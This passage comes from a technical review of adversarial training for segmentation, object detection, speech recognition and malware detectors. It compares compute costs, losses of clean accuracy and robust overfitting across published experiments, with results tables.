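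ADE20K, a set of scene photographs with 150 classes, is harder. Croce and colleagues used the same UPerNet on it, and also Segmenter, a transformer less than half the size of that UPerNet. The cells again list mIoU first.

| Network | Start | Steps | Epochs | Cost | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet | Ordinary | 2 | 128 | 384 | 36.4 / 73.4 | 0.0 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
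| UPerNet | Robust | 2 | 128 | 384 | 34.7 / 72.0 | 15.1 / 45.9 | 1.9 / 5.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| UPerNet | Robust | 5 | 32 | 192 | 25.2 / 68.8 | 13.7 / 56.2 | 5.0 / 30.6 | 0.6 / 4.5 |
| UPerNet | Ordinary | 5 | 128 | 768 | 26.1 / 68.0 | 12.8 / 52.2 | 3.3 / 24.6 | 0.2 / 2.5 |
| UPerNet | Robust | 5 | 128 | 768 | 31.7 / 70.5 | 17.2 / 55.5 | 4.9 / 26.4 | 0.4 / 3.1 |
| Segmenter | Robust | 5 | 32 | 192 | 26.0 / 68.1 | 14.2 / 55.5 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 0.9 / 8.7 |
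| Segmenter | Ordinary | 5 | 128 | 768 | 26.8 / 67.7 | 11.1 / 49.0 | 3.1 / 25.1 | 0.4 / 4.8 |
| Segmenter | Robust | 5 | 128 | 768 | 28.7 / 69.1 | 14.9 / 55.3 | 5.3 / 33.3 | 1.1 / 8.9 |

For both networks, 32 epochs of training from robust weights gave more robustness at every radius than 128 epochs from ordinary weights, with a quarter of the computation, but lowered clean mIoU by a little under one point. Two-step training from ordinary weights failed here even after 128 epochs. With robust weights it worked at 4/255 but was nearly useless at 8/255, where five-step training did much better with half the computation.

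Training UPerNet from robust weights for 128 epochs instead of 32 mainly improved its results on clean images and its mIoU at 4/255. Its pixel accuracy at 8/255 fell from 30.6% to 26.4%, which may be a sign of overfitting. Anyone with a limited training budget would do well to start with a robust backbone, then add attack steps, and only then add epochs.

### Detection at the price of ordinary training

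For object detectors, Li and colleagues avoid most of the $k+1$ factor with FreeAT, the "free" adversarial training that Shafahi and colleagues published in 2019. PGD training computes a gradient, uses it to move the perturbation, and throws away what it could have told the optimiser about the weights. FreeAT uses both halves of every backward pass:

1. Add the current perturbation $\delta$ to a batch, run one forward and one backward pass, and keep the gradients for the weights and for the pixels.
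2. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
3. Move $\delta$ by the full radius in the direction of the sign of the pixel gradient, and clip it to the allowed range.
4. Repeat on the same batch until it has had $m$ turns, then carry $\delta$ over to the next batch.

The program divides the number of epochs by $m$ to keep total compute constant. With $m=4$, a 24-epoch schedule becomes six passes through the data, with four weight updates per batch. This takes 24 units of compute, the same as ordinary training, whereas ten-step PGD would take 264.

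The resulting search is crude. On its first turn, each batch gets a perturbation designed for other images. Later turns use pixel gradients from weights that have since changed. Because $\delta$ starts at zero and always moves by the full radius, each of its entries can only be $-\epsilon$, 0 or $+\epsilon$. The search works despite these limitations. The table gives AP50 on PASCAL VOC for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, with a robust backbone and the same three 20-step attacks at 8/255 as before.

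| Training | Trips through the data | Cost | Clean | Classification attack | Regression attack | Class-weighted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeAT, $m=2$ | 12 | 24 | 75.7 | 25.7 | 45.9 | 26.7 |
| FreeAT, $m=4$ | 6 | 24 | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 | 34.4 |
| FreeAT, $m=6$ | 4 | 24 | 64.7 | 31.1 | 49.7 | 33.8 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24 | 264 | 68.9 | 32.4 | 51.3 | 34.6 |

FreeAT, repeating each batch four times, came within a point of PGD on every score. Li and colleagues put the training time for PGD at "20×", apparently counting ten steps on a schedule of double the standard length. FreeAT also ran on the double-length schedule, so PGD takes about ten times as long, or eleven times if the pass that updates the weights is counted too.

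Besides using the robust backbone, their full recipe takes two precautions. It trains with AdamW, an optimiser common for modern detectors, and sets the backbone's learning rate to a tenth of that used for the other modules. Li and colleagues tested these choices on Faster R-CNN. In the first column, "Detector" means weights from a detector already trained on clean VOC images.

| Starting weights | Optimiser | Backbone learning rate | Clean | Classification attack | Class-weighted attack |
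|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | SGD | full | 44.6 | 15.7 | 16.4 |
| Ordinary ImageNet | AdamW | full | 48.4 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Ordinary detector | SGD | full | 58.5 | 19.0 | 21.8 |
| Ordinary detector | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
| Robust ImageNet | SGD | full | 64.7 | 29.0 | 31.8 |
| Robust ImageNet | SGD | zero | 61.9 | 28.8 | 31.2 |
| Robust ImageNet | SGD | one tenth | 67.9 | 31.1 | 33.6 |
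| Robust ImageNet | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 21.2 | 23.8 |
| Robust ImageNet | AdamW | zero | 64.5 | 30.0 | 32.1 |
| Robust ImageNet | AdamW | one tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 | 34.4 |

Robust weights help only if later training preserves them. Training with AdamW at the full learning rate removed nearly all of their advantage. Freezing the backbone kept most of it, with an AP50 of 30.0 under the classification attack. Freezing saves less computation here than in ordinary training, because the attack still needs gradients passed back through the backbone to the pixels.

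Longer training could replace the robust backbone for segmentation on VOC, but it did not do so for detection. Li and colleagues extended adversarial training tenfold from ordinary weights, and robustness levelled off well below what their recipe achieved. This looks like a real difference between the tasks, but the two groups used different networks, training attacks and radii, so the cause is uncertain. Doubling the length of the recipe raised clean AP50 by 0.4 points and lowered all three scores under attack by 1.0 to 1.2, although the paper describes the effect as "modest gains".

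The benefit extends beyond Faster R-CNN. Li and colleagues trained three quite different detectors at 4/255 on MS-COCO, a larger detection dataset. With an ordinary ResNet-50 backbone, the detectors' AP50 under the classification attack was between 17.7 and 18.6. A robust ResNet-50 raised it to between 25.2 and 27.7. A robust ConvNeXt-T, which is a more robust classifier than the robust ResNet-50, raised it to about 32 for all three. They suggest that a perturbation grows as it passes through successive layers, so a robust backbone limits it before it reaches the modules that draw the boxes.

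### Who pays for the backbone

Most adversarial training on ImageNet uses two or three PGD steps, so Li and colleagues estimate that robust pre-training takes three or four times as much compute as ordinary pre-training. Researchers can avoid this extra computation by downloading a public robust checkpoint. If none exists for their architecture, they have to do the pre-training themselves, as Li and colleagues did when they modified ConvNeXt-T.

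Adversarially pretraining a backbone takes a lot of compute because ImageNet is large. The backbone behind the VOC table above had 300 epochs of two-step training on about 1.28 million images, and its attack steps alone took roughly 770 million image passes. On VOC, which has 8,498 training images, shortening a five-step run from 300 epochs to 50 saves 1,500 units, or about 13 million passes. VOC crops contain some 4.5 times as many pixels as a standard ImageNet crop, so the saving equals about 57 million ImageNet passes. On this rough count, which ignores the decoder, the total saving matches the compute used to pretrain the backbone after 13 or 14 segmentation models.

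A backbone with shorter pre-training may be good enough. For a larger UPerNet, Croce and colleagues started from a ConvNeXt-S that had 50 epochs of two-step training on ImageNet. The UPerNet's pixel accuracy on VOC was 89.1% at 4/255 and 71.0% at 8/255, about the same as the smaller network with the 300-epoch backbone. The larger size may have compensated for the shorter pre-training, though, and comparing these two models can't separate the two effects.

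### Malware that still has to run

For malware detectors that read a list of features, counting passes through the model still gives an estimate of training computation. Al-Dujaili and colleagues ran 50 search steps on each malicious file without having to build a program. By this count, that takes 51 times as much computation as ordinary training on the same file.

Lucas and colleagues ran adversarial training experiments on raw Windows files in 2023. In earlier work, altering a file by in-place replacement had taken an average of 4,424 seconds. One epoch required 55,000 batches with four altered files in each, so at that speed a single epoch would have taken about 31 years.

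They capped the number of passes over each program because their detectors gained most of their robustness from the first few. They also found and fixed unusual cases in which a single attack ran for days. For attacks of five passes, the average time fell from 2,116 to 132 seconds for in-place replacement and from 233 to 63 seconds for displacement. They also spread the work over more than 140 workers on 13 servers, which cut the time per epoch from several months to between one and ten days but did not reduce the total computation.

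Displacement attacks of 1, 3, 5 and 10 passes took 28, 45, 63 and 101 seconds, or about 20 seconds plus 8 per pass. A ten-pass attack therefore took 3.6 times as long as a one-pass attack, whereas under the $k+1$ rule ten steps would take 5.5 times as long as one. Gradients account for little of the time, since choosing displaced code or appended bytes with gradients took at most 12 to 20% longer than choosing at random. FreeAT's trick would therefore save almost no time here, even if there were a way to turn its perturbations into working programs.

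Training also takes more computation as the detector becomes harder to fool. An attack stops as soon as the detector classifies the file as harmless, so attacks finish quickly early in training but later nearly always run to the cap.

### Greedy training and its successor

Greedy training overwrites influential bytes without ensuring that the program still works. This avoids the heavy computation of rewriting code, but it made detectors much worse at recognizing unaltered malware. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced an improved version called GreedyBlock.

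GreedyBlock scores every byte with integrated gradients, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the output. It selects the one to five highest-scoring contiguous blocks, fills them with random values, and uses up to ten gradient steps to choose bytes that make the detector more likely to give the wrong verdict. Contiguous blocks resemble the runs of bytes that displacement and appending attacks insert. Training also uses dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero so that the detector can't depend on a few bytes. GreedyBlock alters only one file per batch, whereas the original method alters half the batch, and training can last up to three epochs.

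The table compares the most robust detector from each type of training. The second column gives the success rate of the most successful attack against that detector, and the third gives the detection rate on unaltered malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The computing times were converted from seconds.

| Training | Best attack's success (%) | Detection rate (%) | Computing time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
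| In-place replacement | 94 | 96 | 341 |
| Displacement | 71 | 93 | 117 |
| Appended bytes | 80 | 87 | 5.8 |
| All three attacks | 33 | 91 | 173 |
| Greedy | 79 | 76 | 2.3 |
| GreedyBlock | 17 | 96 | 10.8 |

Training with GreedyBlock gave better results than training on all three real attacks, and took about a sixteenth of the time. The paper's title still needs qualifying. The best detector took 258 hours, or nearly 11 days, although the fastest GreedyBlock runs took little more than one day. The "months" are the combined time of many workers, while the GreedyBlock figures come from the timestamps of a single process that may have used several processor cores at once, so the comparison may overstate the time saved. However, the times for the real attacks leave out the work of updating the network, which understates the saving.

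The best model's reported robustness is also biased upward, because Lucas, Lin and colleagues chose it from 375 models by attacking them all with the same 100 malicious files they used for the reported result. Those attacks took several months. To shorten the search, they trained a simple predictor of robustness on quick measurements, such as how often the fast appended-byte attack succeeds. Attacking only the 10% of models with the highest predicted robustness nearly always found the best one, but training the predictor first required attack results from a few dozen models.

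The GreedyBlock results are stronger evidence than the original Greedy results that training on files that don't run can help against real attacks. But GreedyBlock changed byte placement, dropout, batch composition and training length all at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much the altered files contributed.

### The claim of 8 to 12 times

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025) write in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* that the adversarial training of Lucas and colleagues takes 8 to 12 times as long as standard training. The published timings don't support a range that narrow, because training on in-place replacement took 59 times as much computation as training on appended bytes.

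Chaudhary and Doppalpudi also report a tenfold "overhead" for adversarial training in their own experiments, defined as the time a defended detector needs to judge a file relative to an undefended one. Adversarial training changes a network's weights but adds none, so the finished detector should run as fast as before. Its reported median, 95th-percentile and 99th-percentile delays are all exactly ten times the baseline, which looks more like a training multiplier applied to running time than a measurement. Their detector reads feature vectors, and for these, PGD with 7 to 11 steps would make *training* take 8 to 12 times as much computation. Their figure is not a sound basis for estimating the computation needed for either raw-file training or deployment.

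### How much of the cost is general

The factor of $k+1$ should also apply to speech recognition, because gradients can be computed for every sample of the waveform. With ten attack steps, each epoch would take about 11 times as much computation. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and an attack that must also keep its noise inaudible may need more computation at each step.

Faster R-CNN was trained on images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, which have 12 times as many pixels as a standard ImageNet crop. Each attack step therefore takes a lot of compute, even though the ratio of adversarial to ordinary training compute is unchanged.

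Even where adversarial training takes several times the compute of ordinary training, the extra compute comes from PGD, not from the min-max objective. FreeAT optimized the same objective with the compute of ordinary training and did almost as well as PGD training against the attacks that Li and colleagues ran. The objective explanation is therefore right that training needs some search for harmful changes, but wrong if it implies that every task needs several times the ordinary compute. The number of steps and epochs depends on the task and the starting weights, as the practice explanation predicts. In malware, the perturbation set determines most of the compute, because malware is the only task in which each example has to be a working program.

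Of the ways to reduce the compute needed for adversarial training, starting from robust weights is the least likely to carry over to all four tasks. Detection and segmentation models can use a robust backbone trained on ImageNet because they also work on photographs. A speech recogniser would need robust weights from a model trained on recordings, and a malware detector would need them from a model trained on programs.

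## Loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs

In object detection, starting adversarial training from robust weights saves computation and recovers some of the accuracy on ordinary images (clean accuracy) that the training would otherwise lose. Image classifiers usually lose clean accuracy when researchers train them adversarially on plenty of data. If better starting weights can raise clean accuracy and robustness together, at least part of this loss is avoidable, although many people consider it necessary for robustness.

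### Why robustness might cost accuracy

The best-known argument that some loss is unavoidable comes from a 2018 paper by Tsipras and colleagues. They describe a two-class problem with one reliable feature and many weak ones. For illustration, suppose the reliable feature equals the class, +1 or −1, in 95% of cases and has the wrong sign in the rest. Suppose also that each of 10,000 weak features is a random number with standard deviation 1, whose mean is 0.03 for class +1 and −0.03 for class −1.

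One weak feature has the right sign about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.87% of the time. Ordinary training will therefore rely on the weak features. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move that mean to −0.03, which makes a classifier that uses the average wrong 99.87% of the time. The same attacker can't turn +1 into −1, so a classifier that reads only the reliable feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

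A cleverer combination of features doesn't help. After the attack, an input from class +1 has weak features that look exactly like those of class −1. If its reliable feature is +1, nobody can tell it from a clean input of class −1 whose reliable feature happens to be wrong. Such misleading inputs make up 5% of the clean data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can mislabel at most a fifth of them, so it can be right on at most a fifth of the attacked inputs that look the same. In general, if the reliable feature is right with probability $p$ (at least one half) and the clean error is $\delta$, then

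$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

which is 19% in this example.

The argument assumes that the reliable feature is sometimes wrong, that the weak features supply information it lacks, and that the attacker can shift all of them at once by at least twice their mean. The conflict disappears if the reliable feature is always right ($p = 1$). It also disappears if the classes lie more than twice the radius apart, because a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier then exists, even if training fails to find it. The argument therefore proves that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but whether it is for photographs, speech or programs depends on the data and the attacker.

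### How much detectors lose

Li and colleagues trained detectors normally, adversarially starting from ordinary weights, and adversarially starting from a robust backbone. Each cell below gives AP50 on clean images, then under the classification attack. FCOS and DN-DETR are newer detectors with quite different designs from Faster R-CNN.

| Detector, dataset and radius | Ordinary training | Adversarial, ordinary weights | Adversarial, robust backbone |
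|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, PASCAL VOC, 8/255 | 76.2 / 1.3 | 54.8 / 20.7 | 58.2 / 25.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC, 8/255 | 80.4 / 0.1 | 58.5 / 19.0 | 69.7 / 32.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, MS-COCO, 4/255 | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 |
| FCOS, MS-COCO, 4/255 | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 |
| DN-DETR, MS-COCO, 4/255 | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 |

Adversarial training lowered clean AP50 by 17 to 25 points when detectors started from ordinary weights, and by 11 to 18 points when they started from a robust backbone. The robust backbone also raised every score under attack. It recovered about half of the lost clean AP50 for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, but only about a sixth for SSD.

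The loss is larger for small objects than these averages suggest. Li and colleagues report average precision by object size on MS-COCO, averaged over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Even with a robust backbone, the three detectors lost 36 to 38% of their clean score on small objects, compared with 20 to 25% on large ones. Their boxes also became less precise, with a loss of 24 to 29% at an overlap threshold of 0.75, compared with 21 to 23% at 0.5. The clean AP50 therefore understates the loss for tasks such as detecting distant pedestrians.

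### Do clean and adversarial images pull the weights apart?

Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, argue that learning clean images conflicts with learning adversarial ones in detectors. They contrast the small loss of accuracy usual in classification with SSD's drop in average precision on PASCAL VOC from 77.5 to 48.0 after training with MTD. However, average precision and classification accuracy aren't directly comparable, and the drop can vary even with the same training method. Li and colleagues also trained SSD with MTD and got a clean AP50 of 55.3.

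The starting weights may explain some of that difference. Li and colleagues began with a detector already trained on clean images, whereas Zhang and Wang (2019), who introduced MTD in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, trained all their models from scratch.

To test for the conflict directly, Dong and colleagues took a detector trained with MTD, trained it slightly further on one batch of images, and measured the change in loss on another batch. When both batches were clean, the loss fell for most images. When one was clean and the other adversarial, the loss rose for most images, regardless of which batch was used for training. Training on adversarial images did more harm to clean images than training on clean images did to adversarial ones.

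They also compared gradients. If $g_c$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on clean images and $g_a$ is the gradient on adversarial images, their measure of "entanglement" is

$$R = \frac{g_c^{\top} g_a}{\|g_a\|^2}.$$

If a network has two weights, and the gradients of its clean and adversarial losses are $g_c = (2, 1)$ and $g_a = (-1, 1)$, then $R = -1/2$. A training step of size 0.1 on the adversarial images changes the weights by (0.1, −0.1), which lowers the adversarial loss by about 0.2 and raises the clean loss by about 0.1.

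Dong and colleagues found high values of $R$ in the MTD detector, with some negative values in the first few layers. They count the high positive values as interference too, because they expect a well-trained robust detector to have learned everything the two kinds of image share, leaving gradients nearly at right angles. That reading is doubtful, because a positive $R$ means that a small step on one kind of image also helps the other. Only the negative values show a conflict in the ordinary sense, and the experiment with the two batches is better evidence for it. Even that experiment examines a detector already trained to one particular set of weights, so it can't rule out other weights that work well on both kinds of image.

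Their remedy, RobustDet, gives the detector several sets of convolution filters and an extra network that mixes them according to how adversarial the image looks. Li and colleagues tested this defence under the name AARD. It kept a clean AP50 of 75.4, close to the 76.2 of ordinary training, but had no robustness, so it isn't evidence that a detector can be both robust and accurate on clean images.

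### Adversarial examples that improve clean accuracy

Adversarial examples can even improve a detector's accuracy on clean images. Chen, Xie and colleagues used them to train EfficientDet detectors, from the small D0 to the large D5, in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021). Their method, Det-AdvProp, makes one adversarial image by attacking the class loss and another by attacking the box loss, then keeps whichever raises the total loss more. They took this rule from Zhang and Wang, who had noticed that the gradients of the two losses often point in different directions and can partly cancel when an attack targets the sum of the losses.

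The training loss adds the losses on the clean and adversarial images. The two kinds of image pass through separate batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values using averages from the training data. Clean and adversarial images have different averages, so a shared set would suit neither. After training, Chen, Xie and colleagues discard the layers for adversarial images, so the finished detector is the same size as an ordinary one.

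The table gives average precision on MS-COCO over the ten overlap thresholds, first on clean images and then on images with 15 kinds of natural corruption, such as noise, snow and JPEG compression. Both kinds of adversarial training used a radius of only 1/255.

| Training | D1 | D3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 300 epochs | 40.2 / 24.4 | 46.8 / 28.8 |
| Ordinary, 900 epochs | 40.3 / 24.4 | 47.0 / 28.8 |
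| Zhang and Wang's adversarial training | 38.0 / 24.7 | 45.3 / 29.9 |
| Det-AdvProp | 40.5 / 25.6 | 47.6 / 30.8 |

The row for 900 epochs is a useful control, because Det-AdvProp takes about three times as much computation per epoch as ordinary training. Longer ordinary training accounts for 0.1 of D1's 0.3-point gain and 0.2 of D3's 0.8-point gain, and it does not improve results on corrupted images. The gains on clean images are small and slightly overstated, because Chen, Xie and colleagues chose between two styles of attack for each detector size by clean accuracy and reported the better one. With the untargeted attack, which only tries to raise the loss, D0, D1 and D2 got slightly worse on clean images.

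Det-AdvProp helped most where data were scarce. In single-class tests with D3, it raised the score by 3.3 points for doughnuts, which had 1,585 training images, but by only 0.3 points for people, which had 66,808. Doughnuts are also smaller objects, so the amount of data isn't the only difference, but the pattern fits Tsipras and colleagues' finding that adversarial training can raise a classifier's clean accuracy when training examples are few.

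This does not refute the trade-off. Chen, Xie and colleagues wanted detectors that cope with bad weather and unfamiliar photographs, and they measured robustness on those rather than under attack. Half of their training loss comes from clean images. In segmentation networks, that mixture gave good clean scores but no robustness to attack. Det-AdvProp is best understood as data augmentation that uses the model's current weights to determine how to alter each picture.

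### Speech recognition as an apparent exception

Two speech studies report fewer errors on ordinary recordings after training with adversarial examples. The better controlled of the two is *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (Sun, Yeh and colleagues, 2018). Sun, Yeh and colleagues trained a network to predict the speech sound in each short stretch of audio from its numerical features. For every batch, they updated the weights on the original features, used FGSM to shift each feature up or down by 0.3, and updated the weights again on the altered batch with the original labels.

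The tests used Aurora-4, a set of read newspaper sentences with and without added noise and a change of microphone. The last three columns add teacher-student training, in which a network trained on clean recordings guides the training of another on the noisy versions. All figures are word error rates, so lower is better.

| Test recordings | Ordinary | Adversarial examples | Teacher-student | Teacher-student, adversarial | Teacher-student, random |
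|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (330) | 3.21 | 3.51 | 2.86 | 3.08 | 3.62 |
| Noisy (1,980) | 6.08 | 5.84 | 5.49 | 5.42 | 5.69 |
| Clean, other microphone (330) | 6.41 | 5.79 | 5.25 | 4.89 | 5.60 |
| Noisy, other microphone (1,980) | 18.11 | 14.75 | 15.80 | 13.09 | 14.89 |
| Average | 11.05 | 9.49 | 9.70 | 8.50 | 9.48 |

The average error rate fell by 14%, but the error rate on clean recordings rose from 3.21% to 3.51%. This rise barely affects the average because clean recordings make up only one fourteenth of the test set. With 330 recordings, the rise could be due to chance, but the rate also rose with teacher-student training, from 2.86% to 3.08%.

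Whether this counts as a gain in clean accuracy depends on whether "clean" includes noisy recordings that no attacker has altered. The network improved on most of those recordings, but it got slightly worse on quiet speech through the familiar microphone, the closest counterpart to a clean photograph.

For the random column, Sun and colleagues replaced the gradient's signs with random ones, keeping the size of the changes and the number of examples the same. The average error was 9.48%, compared with 8.50% for adversarial changes. Altered features therefore help more when the changes follow the direction of the network's gradient, which partly explains the improvement. Adversarial training also lowered the error on the real recordings in CHiME-4, which covers buses, cafés and streets, from 30.55% to 28.82%.

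They set out to improve recognition of natural speech, and their experiments do show that the method is useful as data augmentation. But they never attacked the finished network, so the experiments can't show that a speech recogniser became robust without losing accuracy.

Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020) ran an attack in *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*. Their recogniser produces text both with CTC, which predicts text for each moment of the recording, and with an attention decoder, which writes the transcript piece by piece. They trained it for ten epochs and, in the last five, added adversarial examples to each batch with a probability of 5%. They made these examples with a single gradient step on the sound features.

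The table gives word error rates on TED talks, first on ordinary recordings and then under a one-step attack on the attention decoder. Each row shows the results for a different method of turning the network's output into text.

| Decoding | Ordinary training | Trained on attacks against attention | Trained on attacks against both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 22.8 / 89.1 | 19.6 / 63.3 | 19.8 / 65.0 |
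| Attention and CTC | 18.6 / 89.9 | 16.9 / 56.8 | 16.5 / 58.6 |
| Attention, CTC and a language model | 18.3 / 92.2 | 16.9 / 58.3 | 16.6 / 59.9 |

Kürzinger and colleagues report an improvement of 1.8 points on ordinary recordings, from 18.3% to 16.5%, when each network uses its best setting. When both networks use the same decoding, the improvement ranges from 1.4 to 3.2 points.

A more serious fault is that the comparison does not separate adversarial training from network size. The ordinary network has 50 million parameters, while the adversarially trained ones have 14 million, with fewer and narrower layers, and the comparison includes no ordinary network of the smaller size. A smaller network might suit about 200 hours of speech better, in which case the improvement has nothing to do with adversarial examples.

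The robustness is also modest, with more than half the words still wrong under an attack of the type used in training, which took only one step. The group altered features that don't convert back exactly into sound, so a real attacker would have a different set of possible changes to choose from.

These studies don't show that speech is an exception to the finding from image classification. Sun and colleagues used a fair control but didn't test their models against an attack. Kürzinger and colleagues ran such a test without a fair control. The Whisper-small results from 2026 do show a loss of accuracy, with about a fifth more word errors on clean English speech. Those models were tested only against transferred attacks, so it remains unclear how much accuracy a strongly robust speech model would lose.

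### Malware detectors and false alarms

AutoRobust comes closer to a real exception. In 2024, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues found that it cut attack success to almost nothing, while accuracy in telling malware from harmless programs rose from 99.0% to 99.1%. Accuracy in identifying malware families stayed at 98.8%. They call the small gain surprising and suggest that the adversarial reports act as regularisation, making the detector less likely to memorise accidental details such as file names.

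They also point out that the hardened detector had 15 more rounds of training than the original, so longer training could explain the gain equally well. Robustness is unlikely to be the cause, because their baseline, gradient-based training, reached the same 99.1% while stopping hardly any attacks. The gain is also tiny. If a fifth of their 26,200 programs were in the test set, 0.1 points would be about five programs.

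The absence of a loss is more interesting than the gain because it fits the perturbation explanation. Under that explanation, adversarial training need not reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs when attackers can alter only features that a good detector doesn't need, such as file names. But this detector had an easy task, with only three malware families to recognise.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of how much worse a malware detector becomes, because it combines missed malware with false alarms. About a third of the programs in this dataset are harmless. If the test set has the same mix and all the errors are false alarms, 99.1% accuracy would mean the detector flags 2.7% of harmless programs, far too many for an antivirus product.

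Making a malware detector robust is likely to cause false alarms in particular. Al-Dujaili and colleagues consider an attacker who can add features to a program but not remove them. A robust detector that flags a program with the vector [1,0,0] must then also flag [1,1,0], [1,0,1] and [1,1,1]. If a harmless program has the vector [1,1,1], the detector must either raise a false alarm on it or miss malware that an attacker has altered to match it.

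A detector that is fully robust to additions must flag every harmless program that contains all the features of some malicious one. This conflict with accuracy is unavoidable, as in the example from Tsipras and colleagues, but its size depends on how often harmless programs contain all the features of a piece of malware. Malware with few features will cause the most false alarms. Al-Dujaili and colleagues saw a lower miss rate on unaltered malware with most of their adversarial training methods, but this doesn't show whether accuracy fell overall, because a detector that flags more programs of every kind also misses less malware.

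Adversarial training can raise a malware detector's false-positive rate so much that the detector is useless, however robust it is. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work in which the rate rose to as much as 85% for PDF malware detectors and to 67% for Android ones.

Their own method keeps false alarms much lower by requiring the detector to withstand only insertions or deletions in a few branches of a PDF file's tree structure. It also replaces the attack search with a calculated upper limit on the worst-case loss, so robustness to those changes is proven. The detector has 99.74% accuracy and a 0.56% false-positive rate, and it provably withstands the permitted changes for 92.27% of malicious files, averaged over three types of change.

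The robust PDF detector is about as accurate as ordinary ones, which reach about 99%, but it raises at least five times as many false alarms. The ordinary detectors have false-positive rates below 0.1%, though the comparison is rough because they use other kinds of model. Chen, Wang and colleagues say they chose a small set of permitted changes specifically to keep false alarms down, which suggests that a larger set would have produced more.

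One way to avoid the ambiguity is to fix the false-positive rate and compare how much unaltered malware each detector catches. Lucas, Lin and colleagues did this for raw-file detectors. Their most robust detector, trained with GreedyBlock, caught at least as much unaltered malware as the best detector from each other type of training, so in that comparison greater robustness did not come with worse detection.

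### Radius, starting weights or a real conflict

The radius has a large effect on how much clean accuracy a detector loses. On MS-COCO, averaged over the ten overlap thresholds, adversarial training from ordinary weights lowered the accuracy of Li and colleagues' detectors by 13 to 19 points at a radius of 4/255. Zhang and Wang's method lowered the accuracy of the EfficientDets by 1.5 to 2.2 points at 1/255. The detectors and training lengths also differ, so the gap can't all be attributed to the radius, but a gap this wide is hard to explain without it.

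With Det-AdvProp, the effect of adversarial training on unaltered inputs depends on the size of the network. The smallest EfficientDet scored 34.3 after ordinary training and 34.7, 34.2 and 34.1 after training with targeted attacks at radii of 1, 2 and 3 out of 255. The largest scored 51.3 after ordinary training and 51.5, 51.7 and 51.6 at the same radii. A small network seems to have less capacity to spare for adversarial images.

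Clean accuracy also depends on the starting weights. With the same perturbation radius, optimiser and learning rate, an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN scored 20 points higher in clean AP50 on PASCAL VOC when it started from a robust backbone instead of an ordinary ImageNet one. Its scores under attack were higher too. A researcher who had tried only the ordinary backbone would have attributed those 20 points of lost accuracy to robustness.

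A real conflict between clean accuracy and robustness is harder to isolate, because a test must change only the balance between them. The closest test in detection is Li and colleagues' experiment with FreeAT, in which every run started from the same robust backbone and used the same amount of computation. When they used each batch four times in a row instead of twice, clean AP50 fell by 6 points and AP50 under the classification attack rose by 6.5, which looks like a real trade-off.

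Using each batch six times lowered both scores. More repeats also mean fewer passes through the dataset, and with six repeats the detector made only four passes. Some of the earlier six-point drop in clean AP50 may therefore also have come from the shorter schedule.

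## Robust overfitting during long training

When Li and colleagues trained their detector for twice as long, it gained a little clean accuracy and lost a little robustness. Robust overfitting produces the same pattern in image classification, often on a much larger scale. But a drop in robustness after longer training isn't enough to diagnose robust overfitting, which also requires that the loss on attacked training images keep falling while the loss on attacked test images rises.

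### How much robustness image classifiers lose

In 2020, Rice and colleagues adversarially trained classifiers until convergence and tracked their robust error, the share of attacked test images they misclassified. The table compares the lowest robust error during training with the average over the last five epochs. It also gives the error on clean images at the same two points. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

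| Dataset | Limit on the change | Robust error (%), best → final | Clean error (%), same points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 39.0 → 45.6 | 10.2 → 10.0 |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 25.2 → 26.4 | 7.2 → 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 43.2 → 51.4 | 13.9 → 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 28.4 → 31.1 | 11.3 → 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 71.9 → 78.6 | 47.3 → 45.9 |
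| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 56.8 → 62.5 | 37.5 → 39.9 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.7 → 85.5 | 37.0 → 50.5 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$ | 63.0 → 94.8 | 40.1 → 63.2 |

Robust error rose in all eight cases. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it rose by 8.2 points while clean error fell slightly, so someone monitoring only clean test error would have seen no reason to stop training.

The ImageNet results are the most dramatic but also the least certain. Rice and colleagues continued training two published models instead of training networks from scratch. Robust error fluctuated widely, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points over the last five epochs of the $\ell_\infty$ run. Clean error also rose sharply, so the decline was not limited to robustness. The paper also gives three different values for the $\ell_2$ radius.

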